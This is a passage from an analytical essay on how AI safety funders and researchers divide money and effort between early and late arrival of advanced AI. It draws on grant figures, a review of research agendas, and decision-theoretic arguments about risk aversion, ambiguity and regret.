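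Some of the 2022 inputs are now out of date. AI was then a small part of the business of the big companies doing the best research, so their share prices were a weak guide to AI progress. In November 2026 The Rundown AI reported that Anthropic had completed the biggest stock market flotation ever. Shares in a company that sells little except AI should follow AI progress more closely, though they could still collapse if a rival took the lead or a government halted development. They also rise only when progress is faster than investors expect.

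The gains in AI shares during 2025 and 2026 don't show that buying more is a good hedge. Someone who buys them because they think the market underestimates AI is investing for profit, which may be sensible but is a separate reason from hedging. Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies already have a large hedge, and may need to sell some shares to have enough money if AI comes late.

Large funders may also be unable to spend most of their money well if AI comes very soon. If a dollar did only half as much good when AI arrived early, the AI shares in the first example would do 13% less good than the diversified portfolio. AI shares are therefore a better hedge for a fund that can pay existing teams within weeks than for a foundation that needs two years to set up a new programme.

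## What funders and research groups have done

Large foundations can learn to act within weeks. Coefficient Giving, the biggest private funder of AI safety, recently took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on the subject. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the chance that transformative AI will arrive within a few years as one reason for the hurry. In 2016, under its old name of Open Philanthropy, the organisation first bet on early arrival, though it thought the chance was much smaller then.

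### From one chance in ten to a billion dollars a year

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky estimated in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He was much more confident that the chance was at least 1%.

Karnofsky had once thought that technical research done so early would probably be irrelevant, because AI would change too much before it became dangerous. He changed his mind because the objection was weaker if AI might arrive within 20 years, and because conversations about open technical problems had persuaded him that some, such as how to stop a system from tampering with its reward signal, were worth working on whenever AI might arrive. He regarded 20 years as urgent for a philanthropist because research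 fields and institutions grow slowly. If he had thought the chance of AI within 20 years was negligible, he would still have funded the area, but with lower priority. At first he committed mainly senior staff time, because he wasn't sure he would find large grants to make.

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, published that December, sets out a broader policy for dividing money. It recommends putting substantial resources behind each plausible "worldview", meaning a set of very debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as reducing global catastrophic risks or improving the lives of farm animals. His main argument is that giving has diminishing returns. Suppose one of ten causes is five times as good as each of the others, and giving a cause ten times as much money does only twice as much good. If a tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good in an ordinary cause, it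 does 5 in the best one. Spending everything on the best cause then does 10 units of good, while an even split does 14. An uneven split can do even more. If value rises with a power of spending that fits Karnofsky's figures (an exponent of about 0.3), giving the best cause just over half the money and dividing the rest evenly does nearly 16.

This reasoning applies equally well to AI scenarios, but some of Karnofsky's other arguments don't. He doubted that anyone could measure the welfare of chickens and humans on one scale, and he imagined people with different values agreeing to share resources before they knew who would be rich. But early and late arrival of advanced AI are rival predictions, so a funder can weigh them by probability and leverage. Karnofsky didn't recommend his policy to someone giving $100,000 a year, for whom returns would hardly diminish.

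In 2018 Open Philanthropy planned to divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for whether to make a grant or save the money. It expected at least half of the capital to go to buckets for the long-term future, and about 10% to conventional charity. AI safety would therefore compete for money with pandemic prevention, but not directly with malaria nets. The plan protected AI safety's budget but did not settle which AI scenarios to prepare for.

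Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a deliberate hedge within AI safety. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, has no single theory of how to make AI go well, so the organisation spreads its bets and supports work that "seems robustly good across many different futures". One team, under Claire Zabel, plans only for transformative AI arriving within the next few years. The other AI teams each cover a theme and hedge across possible arrival dates. The letter does not give the amount of money behind each scenario.

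Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. As recently as March, Berger warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically this year, because he would rather create organisations that could use more money later.

Technical safety grants more than tripled in 2025, from $46 million to $157 million. Berger says better models had made safety experiments easier, so research was held back more by a shortage of money and people than of ideas. Coefficient Giving gives two reasons for the increase in 2026. Its leaders now expect AI sooner, and they expect a wave of new donations that existing organisations are too small to use well. Since hiring takes time, they would rather pay those organisations to grow now, and this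 second reason would hold even if AI arrived late.

Coefficient Giving's recent grants cover short periods, including more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. The subjects included law and international coordination, where work may take much longer to produce results.

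Funders can support slow work even with short grants, by renewing them. In 2019 one funder gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The first cohort under that name had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. A funder who was sure in 2019 that AI would arrive by 2022 would have had little reason to support the project.

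### Letting evaluators disagree

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets variety in a different way, by not asking its evaluators to agree. It organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Each evaluator estimates how much good giving each applicant another dollar would do, and how quickly that value falls as the applicant gets more. Tallinn makes similar estimates of the value of deferring to each evaluator. An algorithm then takes the evaluators in turn and distributes money according to each one's estimates (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Tallinn can adjust the result.

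The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process intentionally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund over projects that all of them would fund, according to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. Suppose one evaluator values a treaty project at 10 per dollar and another values it at nothing, while both value a new safety test at 6. If the fund averaged their scores, the test would beat the treaty project by 6 to 5. Because the evaluators take turns allocating money instead, the first funds the treaty project and the second funds the test.

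A project suited to one unlikely scenario can therefore get funding if a single evaluator takes that scenario seriously. But a project that the other evaluators think is harmful can also get funding, which matters when people disagree about how hard alignment is. Averaging the evaluators' ratings would at least take those objections into account.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had twelve evaluators and recommended $34.33 million. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* also gives the recommendations of an artificial thirteenth evaluator, which used the average of everyone's estimates. This average evaluator recommended nothing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. Three evaluators concerned with freedom recommended $1.56 million, 97% of what MIRI got. The contrast is a little misleading,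 because two of the six evaluators in the main group lead MIRI and presumably had to abstain. The average evaluator may also have recommended less because others had already offered MIRI money.

The fund chose fairness and freedom as the themes of its specialist groups, not timelines or takeoff speeds, so any hedging between AI scenarios is a side effect of evaluators' different beliefs. If all twelve evaluators had come to expect AI in 2028, having them take turns would have done little for work aimed at 2045.

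Manifund, an online funding platform, leaves even more to individual choice by giving "regrantors" their own budgets. In 2025, thirteen of them gave away $2 million. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each of them knows a few opportunities that nobody else has noticed.

These independent choices involve little of the field's money. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives rough figures for the main private funders. For 2025 they add up to about $540 million, of which Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters. The expected total for 2026 is about $1.8 billion, and Coefficient Giving's share falls to 56%, mainly because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and the OpenAI Foundation are growing. These totals count some money twice and leave out governments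 and companies.

A few people also choose most of the grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. That is 15 times what Manifund's thirteen regrantors together gave away in 2025. This concentration makes Coefficient Giving's decision to hedge more important than any other funder's, because small donors can't afford to correct a large mistake by the main funder.

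### Theorists who changed their plans

MIRI has changed its strategy more sharply than any other research group. For most of its history it studied the mathematics of how a superintelligent agent should reason, because it assumed that alignment was hard enough to need a new theory and that researchers might finish one in time. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy first, public communication second and research third. It still thought alignment was hard, but now considered research very unlikely to succeed before somebody built superintelligence. The international agreement proposed by Scher and Abecassis, who work at MIRI, is a product of the new strategy.

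MIRI switched from alignment theory to pursuing an agreement on superintelligence, instead of dividing its effort between them. The theoretical work depended on alignment being hard, superintelligence arriving late and the theory succeeding. The new strategy still depends on alignment being hard, but an agreement could itself delay superintelligence. A small organisation has good reason to specialise like this, provided that others continue the theoretical work.

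Some funders support slower theoretical work, on small budgets. The 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1.7 million, 5% of its money, for six theoretical groups. The largest share was $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, half of which goes through MIRI. According to Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin*, Coefficient Giving recommended $1.65 million over three years from May 2025 for Scott Aaronson's work on AI safety and computational complexity, the study of how much computation problems require.

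Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is also for theory, but on a very different schedule. In 2026 it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs. Resolution thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years. It also thinks AI can now make real theoretical progress, so it plans to combine leading researchers with large amounts of AI labour. If the work doesn't produce a reliable way to align AI, the group hopes at least to find evidence of why alignment is hard.

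One of the six theoretical groups, Timaeus, has since merged with Resolution. Timaeus began in August 2023 with $143,000 from four Manifund regrantors. Manifund compares these grants to an investment and calculates that they have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million. That figure measures how much another funder later paid, so it doesn't show that the research made AI safer. But the growth does show how quickly plans for theory have changed, since theory looked like a subject for patient academics in 2023 and three years later its largest grant assumed there might be only a few years left.

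If Resolution is wrong about AI's usefulness, it will have hired many theorists at well above academic salaries for a project that still needs decades. But if AI arrives late, the theorists could continue the work more slowly, as long as someone keeps paying them.

Two British public programmes also support research that might take a long time. The UK AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers in fields including complexity theory and cognitive science. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned to spend £59 million on Safeguarded AI, led by David Dalrymple. The programme aims to have AI produce designs and decisions together with mathematical evidence that they meet a safety specification.

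Both programmes are bets that ordinary testing won't be enough and that there is time to develop something better. Faster AI progress leaves less time but also helps Safeguarded AI, because models have become very good at writing formal proofs. But a proof is only as good as the description of the world it relies on, and AI's success in pure mathematics doesn't provide that description.

### What technical researchers published

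Budgets are a poor guide to which scenarios researchers are preparing for. The best count of their work is the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an Arb Research project that lists papers and posts from the year to November 2025 by research agenda. Its lists have 772 entries in total, excluding the separate lists for companies and counting some works more than once.

| Kind of work | Entries | Share |
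|---|---|---|
| Shaping, monitoring or controlling models' behaviour | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations, including deliberate attacks on models | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Many AIs, and whose values they should serve | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by construction, such as mathematical guarantees | 13 | 2% |

About four-fifths of the entries are in the first three rows, most of which involve studying or testing existing models. Theory and safety by construction, which depend least on existing models, make up 10%. Only one agenda, with seven entries, is based on the possibility that later AI will run on a different kind of computing system, where today's methods of inspecting and steering models would not work.

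The *Shallow Review* estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", which means repeatedly adjusting models to improve their behaviour. The review has only 18 entries for that agenda, because most of the staff work in companies' training teams. It estimates that only 2 to 20 people work on weak-to-strong generalisation. Companies would employ most of the 500 even if nobody feared a catastrophe, since customers want well-behaved models. Their number is therefore poor evidence of where people worried about catastrophe have chosen to work.

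The review's classification of agendas by problem is more relevant to alignment difficulty. The *Shallow Review* counts 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 that address the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist correction. If models learn human values easily from human writing but still resist being switched off, this balance is wrong. But 24 small agendas could employ fewer people than 6 large ones, so the numbers measure the variety of approaches better than the amount of effort.

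The reviewers also spent only about two hours on each entry, and they mostly found work that somebody could already write up as a paper. One research group complained that three of its entries had working links but made-up titles. The review leaves out policy and strategy, and the period it covers ended before funding surged in 2026.

### Does the field lean too early?

In an essay for Forethought, Ord suspects that specialists may be betting on advanced AI arriving early, and he cites as support that there are many more calls for work on very short timelines than on long ones. Levin guessed on his blog, Multiplier, that the field's split of effort might not be far from his leverage-adjusted weights, which give 32% to the years after 2032.

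The published work fits Ord's suspicion better. If only theory and safety by construction count as aimed at those later years, their share is 10%, compared with Levin's 32%. Reaching 32% would mean also counting all the work on multiple AIs and their values, and about half of the interpretability research. Some of that research could stay useful, such as general discoveries about how neural networks form concepts, but much of the rest concerns the internal workings of particular models that companies will soon retire.

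However, a research topic doesn't reveal a researcher's forecast. People study current models because they can experiment on them now, and someone who expects transformative AI in 2045 might do the same. The *Shallow Review* lists assumptions behind steering, a technique that alters a model's internal activity while it runs. They include that language models might scale to AGI and that progress is generally smooth, neither of which specifies when transformative AI will arrive. The counts therefore show a large bet that AI will continue to resemble today's, which is most likely if transformative AI arrives early.

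Levin was also writing about the whole field, and the review omits the work most suited to late arrival, such as building institutions. In 2025 technical safety accounted for roughly 45% of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and field-building. If a tenth of the technical money was aimed at the years after 2032, in line with the published work, half of the money for security and field-building would also have to be aimed at those years for the total to reach 32%. Field-building could supply much of that, because a researcher who trains in 2025 may still be working in 2040. But training programmes also send people into urgent jobs within months, so not all of their budget counts as spending on late arrival.

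So Ord is probably right that technical research leans towards early arrival, though Levin's guess could still be right for the field as a whole. Leaning early may be reasonable, because late arrival would leave time for much more work and private funding may more than triple this year. It is harder to justify for slow steps such as training supervisors for a new research field.

A better test would be to ask the people doing the work when they expect it to be useful, and how useful it would be if AI came ten years earlier or later. Coefficient Giving could cover more than half of the private funding by adding these two questions to its grant investigations.

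## What hedging costs, and whether the cost is justified

Suppose Coefficient Giving asked those two questions and learned that it had spent too much on the next few years and too little on the 2030s. If returns diminish, the loss would be smaller than the amount of misallocated money suggests, because the extra work on the next few years would still have done some good.

### The loss from a wrong division

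With logarithmic returns, and nobody else paying for any of the work, each world's share of the budget should be proportional to its probability times its stakes. Let wᵢ be the right shares and qᵢ the shares the funder actually uses, with each set adding up to 1. A budget of B then does an amount of good equal to

Σ wᵢ ln(qᵢB) = ln B + Σ wᵢ ln qᵢ

This is highest when every qᵢ equals wᵢ, so the wrong shares lose

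L = Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/qᵢ)

L is easier to interpret as an equivalent budget cut. The budget appears in the total only as ln B, so using the wrong shares loses as much as using the right shares with the budget cut by a fraction 1 − e^(−L). If L is 0.1, using the wrong shares is as bad as losing 9.5% of the budget.

Levin's two sets of weights for AI careers can serve as competing views of the right share for each period. The first set, based on the importance of the decisions in each period, is 15% before 2029, 25% for 2029–2032, 20% for 2033–2036 and 40% after that. The second set, which adds his adjustment for leverage, is 44%, 24%, 19% and 13% for the same periods. The entries below give the equivalent budget cut.

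| Shares the funder uses | If 15/25/20/40 is right | If 44/24/19/13 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 15/25/20/40 | 0 | 26.5% |
| 44/24/19/13 | 26.6% | 0 |
| The average of the two | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 25% for each period | 6.5% | 9.7% |

Allocating the budget according to the wrong view is as bad as losing a little over a quarter of it. Splitting the difference between the two views costs about 7% of the budget whichever is right, and even an equal division, which needs no forecast, costs less than 10%. These figures are only illustrative, because Levin's multipliers are very uncertain and the formula leaves out everyone else's spending.

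A funder who is at least 76% sure of one view should expect to lose less by following it than by averaging the two. But weighting each view by the chance that it is right gives the highest expected value of any division. Someone 80% sure of the 15/25/20/40 view should use 21/25/20/35 (rounded). For a funder who is unsure, this kind of hedge therefore does not reduce expected value. The 7% is only the loss they would have avoided by knowing which view was right.

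The largest losses come from leaving an important scenario with almost no funding. If early arrival should get 30% of the money and late arrival 70%, giving early arrival 50% is like losing 8% of the budget, but giving it 10% is like losing 14%, and giving it 1% is like losing 54%. Giving it nothing is like losing the whole budget, however much good the late-arrival work does, which suggests that the assumption of logarithmic returns is unrealistic at that point.

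Spreading a budget loses much more if returns are linear than if they are logarithmic. With linear returns, if one option does three times as much good per dollar as another, an even split does a third less good than spending everything on the better option. With logarithmic returns and weights of three to one, an even split does as much good as the best split would with 12% less money.

Models of when to spend money give losses of a similar size. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, considered a funder who is almost certain of medium timelines and then becomes almost certain of short ones. Changing its spending to match increases the value of that spending by 40%. When the funder instead moves from short to medium timelines, the increase is 20%. The outdated schedule therefore wasted about 29% of what the money could have achieved when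 the funder had expected AI too late, and about 17% when it had expected AI too early. Small changes in the funder's confidence hardly affected the best schedule.

A fixed spending rule can do almost as well as the best schedule or much worse, depending on timelines and how difficult success is. Cook and Corlouer compared their best schedules with spending a constant 2% of capital a year on research and 2% on influence. The best schedule did 39% better if the median arrival date was 2030 and success was moderately difficult, but less than 2% better if the date was 2050 and success was hard.

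### Why small donors should usually pick one thing

A small donor has to account for other people's spending, because it makes up nearly all of the total. In the earlier example, early arrival had a 30% chance and 10 units of effort from others, while late arrival had a 70% chance and 100 units. The entries below show how much of its impact a funder would lose by splitting its money evenly between the two cases.

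| Funder's budget | Best division | Loss from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | All on early arrival | 37% |
| 20 units | All on early arrival | 17% |
| 100 units | 53 early, 47 late | Less than 0.1% |

The smallest funder loses the most from hedging because it spends too little to change much how much good the next dollar does in either scenario. Its first dollar does over four times as much good if spent on early arrival, and its last dollar still does about four times as much.

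*The one charity theorem* gives an informal proof that a donor with a small budget should give all of it to the charity where an extra dollar does the most good. The proof assumes that the good done depends smoothly on what each charity receives, which makes the relationship almost linear over a small enough range. A donor who is unsure which charity is best should still give everything to their best guess. Keeping the money to give later, with better information, counts as one more option.

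Diminishing returns can have very little effect on a small gift. If a donor gives $5,000 to a training programme that spends $5 million a year, and returns are logarithmic, the last dollar does 0.1% less good than the first. The donor should therefore switch to another programme partway through the gift only if that programme is within 0.1% of being as good, and nobody can compare AI safety projects that precisely.

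The proof also fails when the recipient needs only a small amount. If a student needs $8,000 to finish a project, a donor with $20,000 should pay for it and use the rest elsewhere. The proof can fail, too, if a project needs a known minimum to go ahead, though a donor seldom knows whether their gift will be the one that reaches it.

Having given to one charity isn't a reason for donors to move on to another, though those who split their gifts often feel that they have done their bit. Landsburg (1997), in *Giving your all*, asks such a donor to imagine that a stranger has just given $100 to the charity they planned to support first. Few people would skip the charity for that reason, yet the stranger's $100 reduces its need for more money exactly as much as the donor's own $100 would.

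Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, accepts that there can be good reasons to support several charities, but thinks the most persuasive ones apply to large grant-making institutions. In AI safety, a foundation that gives away hundreds of millions of dollars uses up the best opportunities of each kind, so it should spread its money. Someone giving $5,000 should look at work the foundation hasn't funded.

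If big funders have already balanced the field so well that another dollar does equal good anywhere, it makes no difference whether a small donor splits their gift. But when many small donors choose at the same time from the same information, they may all choose the same thing. They could avoid this by choosing at random. If 1,000 donors giving equal amounts want 30% of their combined money to go to work on early AI arrival, each could pick that work with a 30% chance, and about 300 would. Each donor could also split their gift 30/70, but that would mean processing 2,000 donations instead of 1,000.

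People who give their time have a further reason to specialise, since skills take years to build. For example, an engineer and a lawyer might each do 10 units of work a year in their own field and 2 in the other's. If both specialise, technical work and governance get 10 units each. If both split their time equally, each field gets 6 units, so the balance is the same but 40% of the work is lost.

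### Risk aversion about how things turn out

A risk-averse person prefers a guaranteed amount of something to a gamble with the same average. With money, the usual reason is that an extra $1,000 matters less to the rich than to the poor. The returns to charitable effort also diminish, but much more slowly, so the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Risk aversion* concludes that altruists should be close to risk-neutral in this sense. The logarithmic rule already allows for diminishing returns. Pure risk aversion, a dislike of gambling with value itself, is the harder case.

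Two hypothetical projects cost the same. Option A helps only if AI arrives early, while Option B helps a little whether AI arrives early or late. The entries show the risk of catastrophe.

| | AI comes early | AI comes late | Total at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 40% | 10% | 25.0% |
| Option A | 38% | 10% | 24.0% |
| Option B | 39.1% | 9.1% | 24.1% |

If the only thing that matters is whether humanity suffers a catastrophe, even a risk-averse person should choose option A, although option B looks like the cautious choice. Risk aversion is a willingness to accept a worse average outcome to avoid bad ones. Here the only bad outcome is a catastrophe, which is less likely under A.

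The best-known philosophical defence of pure risk aversion leads to the same conclusion. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, values a gamble by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement in turn. Ordinary expected value multiplies each improvement by the probability, p, of getting at least that much. Buchak allows people to multiply by a function r(p) instead. A cautious person might use p², which gives unlikely improvements much less weight. If catastrophe is worth 0 and survival 100, option A is worth 100 × 0.76² = 57.8 and option B 100 × 0.759² = 57.6. Option A is worth more under any r(p) that rises with p, because its probability of survival is higher.

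Risk aversion can change the choice when there are more than two outcomes, though it doesn't necessarily favour hedging. Suppose there is a 25% chance of catastrophe, worth 0, a 50% chance of a decent future, worth 50, and a 25% chance of a great one, worth 100. A safety project would shift one percentage point of probability from catastrophe to the decent future. A project to improve society's institutions would shift 1.2 points from the decent future to the great one, so its expected value is 20% higher. Under the risk-averse weighting p², however, the safety project is about two and a half times as good.

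Buchak finds the same pattern when comparing three programmes with equal expected value. A risk-averse donor ranks the programme that makes a disaster less likely first, the one that brings a small, steady benefit second, and the one that makes a wonderful outcome more likely third. For AI safety, this is a reason to concentrate on preventing the worst outcomes and to give less to work on improving a future without a takeover.

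Buchak finds a case for splitting gifts. Suppose each $100 given to either of two charities does 1 or 2 units of good, with even odds. Giving $200 to one charity does 2 or 4 units, while splitting it often does 3. If the charities' results are independent, the cautious p² weighting values the single gift at 2.5 and the split at 2.625. If exactly one charity must turn out to be the effective one, the split is better still, because it always does 3 units. Work on early and late arrival has this structure, since one or the other will happen.

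The calculation assumes that nothing else is uncertain, though, and Buchak points out that realistic background uncertainty can reverse the result. If one charity does the most good when things are going badly, it works as insurance, and a risk-averse donor should give it everything. Option A is like that, because it helps only when AI arrives early and the danger is greater. A risk-averse donor should also give to only one charity if everyone else is giving to the other, to balance the group's giving. Small donors already have a reason to do this, regardless of risk aversion, because the charity is neglected.

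Snowden argues that people may be as risk-averse as they like about their own welfare, but should maximise expected welfare when choosing for others. Buchak leaves open whether donors should use their own attitude to risk, that of the people they want to help, or some objectively correct one. She thinks many ways of answering would lead to caution, since many people are risk-averse. Wilkinson (2022) considers followers of evidential decision theory, who treat their choices as evidence about things those choices don't cause. He argues that, on plausible assumptions about the world, they should rank moral choices by expected value whatever their attitude to risk. A funder choosing between options A and B doesn't have to settle any of this, because all these views favour A.

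### Wanting to have made a difference

Option B does appeal to donors who are cautious in another way. There is an even chance that AI comes late and A doesn't reduce the risk at all. A donor who hates that prospect might value a reduction at the square root of its size in percentage points. A then scores 0.71 on average, and B scores 0.95. To match B, A would have to cut the risk by 3.6 points instead of 2 if AI comes early, an average of 1.8 points against B's 0.9. This donor would therefore turn down projects that do almost twice as much good as B.

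Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, use the term "difference-making risk aversion" for wanting to reduce the risk that one's own efforts achieve nothing, even if the expected benefit is lower. In one of their examples, a donor is choosing between malaria nets and deworming, and thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. If he splits his money, the chance that it achieves nothing might fall to 25%. But he thinks nets are slightly better on average, so splitting also reduces the expected benefit. They argue that such choices conflict with benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever makes the world better.

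Part of their argument uses a coin toss. If the donor does nothing, the world's value will be 10 after heads and 0 after tails.

| | World after heads | World after tails | Difference made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady project | 20 | 10 | 10 either way |
| Variable project | 10 | 20 + x | 0 or 20 + x |

A donor who dislikes risk in the difference they make will choose the steady project if x is small. Under the square-root rule, they will choose it for any x below 20. (The 2022 working paper puts the limit at 2.5, which its own figures don't support.) Yet the world has an even chance of being worth 10 or 20 with the steady project, and 10 or slightly more than 20 with the variable one. The variable project is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach the highest, so it stochastically dominates the steady one. Greaves and colleagues think nobody who cares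 only about the state of the world could prefer a dominated option.

Option A dominates option B in the same way, because it makes survival more likely. If the world either survives or doesn't, and neither project ever causes a catastrophe, then each project either prevents one or changes nothing. A has a 1.0% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and B has a 0.9% chance. B is guaranteed to lower the risk, but more than 99% of the time the outcome would have been the same without it. Only someone who values a lower chance of catastrophe in itself has a reason to prefer B.

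Cautious donors can also do badly as a group. In another of the paper's examples, each of two people can save slightly fewer than two lives for certain, or take a gamble that saves either four or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one will succeed. Each person would rather not risk saving nobody, so both choose the safe option and together save slightly fewer than four lives. If both had gambled, they would have saved four for certain.

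Two funders can achieve more by specialising, one in early AI and the other in late AI, than by each hedging separately. Suppose one can fund a project worth 4 if AI comes early and nothing otherwise, and the other can fund a project worth 4 if AI comes late and nothing otherwise. Each could instead fund a mixed project worth 1.9 in either case. Two mixed projects would be worth 3.8 in total whenever AI arrives, while the two specialised projects would be worth 4 and leave the pair just as well hedged.

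A defender of difference-making could say that the two funders should care about the difference they make together, which would lead them to choose the specialised projects. Greaves and colleagues accept that this solves the problem, but ask why the group should be those two people instead of everyone. People working on AI safety might, as a group, be just as reluctant to discover that they had made no difference, and so hedge more than they would if they were maximising expected value. They would then be accepting a higher risk of catastrophe for a better chance that their own work had mattered.

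Someone could also rule out dominated options and use difference-making only to choose among the rest, though this would rule out option B. Or they could reject the dominance principle and hold that it matters which futures they help in, as well as how good the future is likely to be. That position is consistent, but it is hard to see why the people a catastrophe would harm should accept a greater chance of one for that reason.

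Caring about the outcome doesn't always prevent this kind of waste either. In another case from the paper, a programme will save 50 or 150 lives at even odds. A cautious funder changes it so that it saves 96 for certain. A risk-neutral funder then changes it again, so that it saves 48 or 148 at even odds, because the average of 98 is higher. Each has acted sensibly by their own standards, but together they have lost two lives however the gamble turns out. Funders with different attitudes to risk should therefore talk to each other before hedging against each other's grants.

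Greaves and colleagues suspect that many people who prefer a surer way of making a difference really want their own lives to be meaningful. They don't call this wrong in general, but they doubt that it makes sense for someone who finds meaning in helping others, since that person would be helping less to feel surer of having helped.

### When the odds themselves are unclear

The comparison of options A and B used even odds for early arrival, but nobody knows the odds that precisely. A donor might say only that the chance of early arrival is between 30% and 70%. Many people dislike betting on odds they don't know, even when the average odds are equal, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In the standard experiment, they would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture of the two.

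Ambiguity aversion is another possible reason to hedge. Buchak shows that splitting money between two projects reduces ambiguity only if a high chance of success for one means a low chance for the other. Early and late AI arrival fully meet this condition because their chances always add up to 100%. A donor who has two equally good projects, one for each case, can remove the ambiguity by giving half to each.

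As with risk, it matters whether the donor dislikes ambiguity about the world or about their own contribution. The entries below give the total risk of catastrophe for three possible chances of early arrival.

| Chance of early arrival | Neither project | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19.0% | 18.4% | 18.1% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 24.0% | 24.1% |
| 70% | 31.0% | 29.6% | 30.1% |

A donor who judges each project by the least it might achieve will choose B, which always cuts the risk by 0.9 percentage points, whereas A might cut it by only 0.6. But if the donor instead wants to limit the worst-case total risk, A is the better choice because it leaves that risk at 29.6% rather than 30.1%. This is because A helps most when early arrival is likely, which is also when the total risk is highest. So a donor who dislikes ambiguity about the total risk has a stronger reason to choose A than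 one who uses even odds.

Greaves and colleagues find that ambiguity aversion about one's own contribution can also make a group do worse. Suppose two people each bet on one of the urns, one on black and the other on red. A winning bet on the known urn saves 10 lives, and one on the unknown urn does slightly more good. If both use the same urn, exactly one of them will win. They would therefore be certain to do more good if both chose the unknown urn, but each avoids it because they don't know their own odds. Greaves and colleagues are less critical of ambiguity aversion than of risk aversion in one respect, which is that on reasonable definitions an ambiguity-averse donor need never choose a dominated option.

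The simplest response to unclear odds is often to find out more. Cook's estimates suggest that correcting a confident mistake about timelines could be worth 20% to 40% of a funder's impact, which would justify a great deal of forecasting. Better forecasts are worth less to a funder that already gives substantial weight to both early and late arrival, because they would change its plans less.

### Regret

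Toby Ord thinks much of the planning around AI timelines is an attempt to avoid regret. Choosing a plan that minimises regret instead of maximising impact is one of the 14 mistakes listed in his 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He gives the example of writing a new book and having transformative AI arrive while the publisher is typesetting it. He would feel terrible, but starting the book could still have been the right decision.

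Ord similarly defends the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's search for a different way to build AI, with stronger guarantees of alignment. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, says the project will probably seem a little irrelevant if AI starts to improve itself rapidly next year. Ord replies that it could matter a great deal if governments one day consider a treaty to delay superintelligence. They might decide against a delay if they thought the only way to avoid the danger was to give up the benefits for good. If a credible safer method were in development, they could delay and still expect to get the benefits later.

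Decision theorists have a formal version of regret avoidance, called minimax regret. It measures how far each option falls short of the best one in each world, and favors the option whose worst shortfall is smallest. The worst shortfall for option A is 0.9 points, which occurs if AI comes late. For option B it is 1.1 points, which occurs if AI comes early, so minimax regret favors A.

A third option, C, cuts the risk by 1.5 points if AI comes late and does nothing if it comes early. At even odds, its average cut is 0.75 points, the smallest of the three. But including C raises A's shortfall under late arrival to 1.5 points, while B's worst shortfall stays at 1.1, so the rule now selects B. C therefore changes the choice between A and B, even though nobody should choose C at those odds. The rule also ignores probabilities, so its choices would be the same if early arrival had only a 1% chance.

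Everyday regret doesn't consistently lead people to hedge. Today it may discourage a researcher from starting a ten-year project, because AI could arrive before the project is finished. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt worried that people would instead avoid preparing for AI to arrive early, because that work would look like a waste if AI came late. What people expect to regret seems to depend on which failure is easier to picture, and that changes with the news.

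A personal stake in a forecast can also distort what people hope for. Greaves and colleagues describe a volunteer who hopes that a landslide is severe because he would then save six people instead of two, even though 14 people would die instead of one. A researcher who has staked her career on advanced AI arriving early could start to hope for that in the same way, and then read the evidence as supporting it. A funder can guard against this by getting its forecasts from people whose jobs don't depend on the answer.

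Regret is still unpleasant, and a decision can reasonably consider that. A commenter on *Longtermism risk and extinction* suggests testing whether regret is behind a cautious choice by imagining that you will forget the decision as soon as you make it. Someone who would then drop the hedge was protecting their own feelings. One person's disappointment matters very little compared with a change in the risk of catastrophe, but it can affect how long they stay in the field. A hedge that reduces a researcher's yearly output by 10% is worthwhile if it keeps her working for nine years instead of eight.

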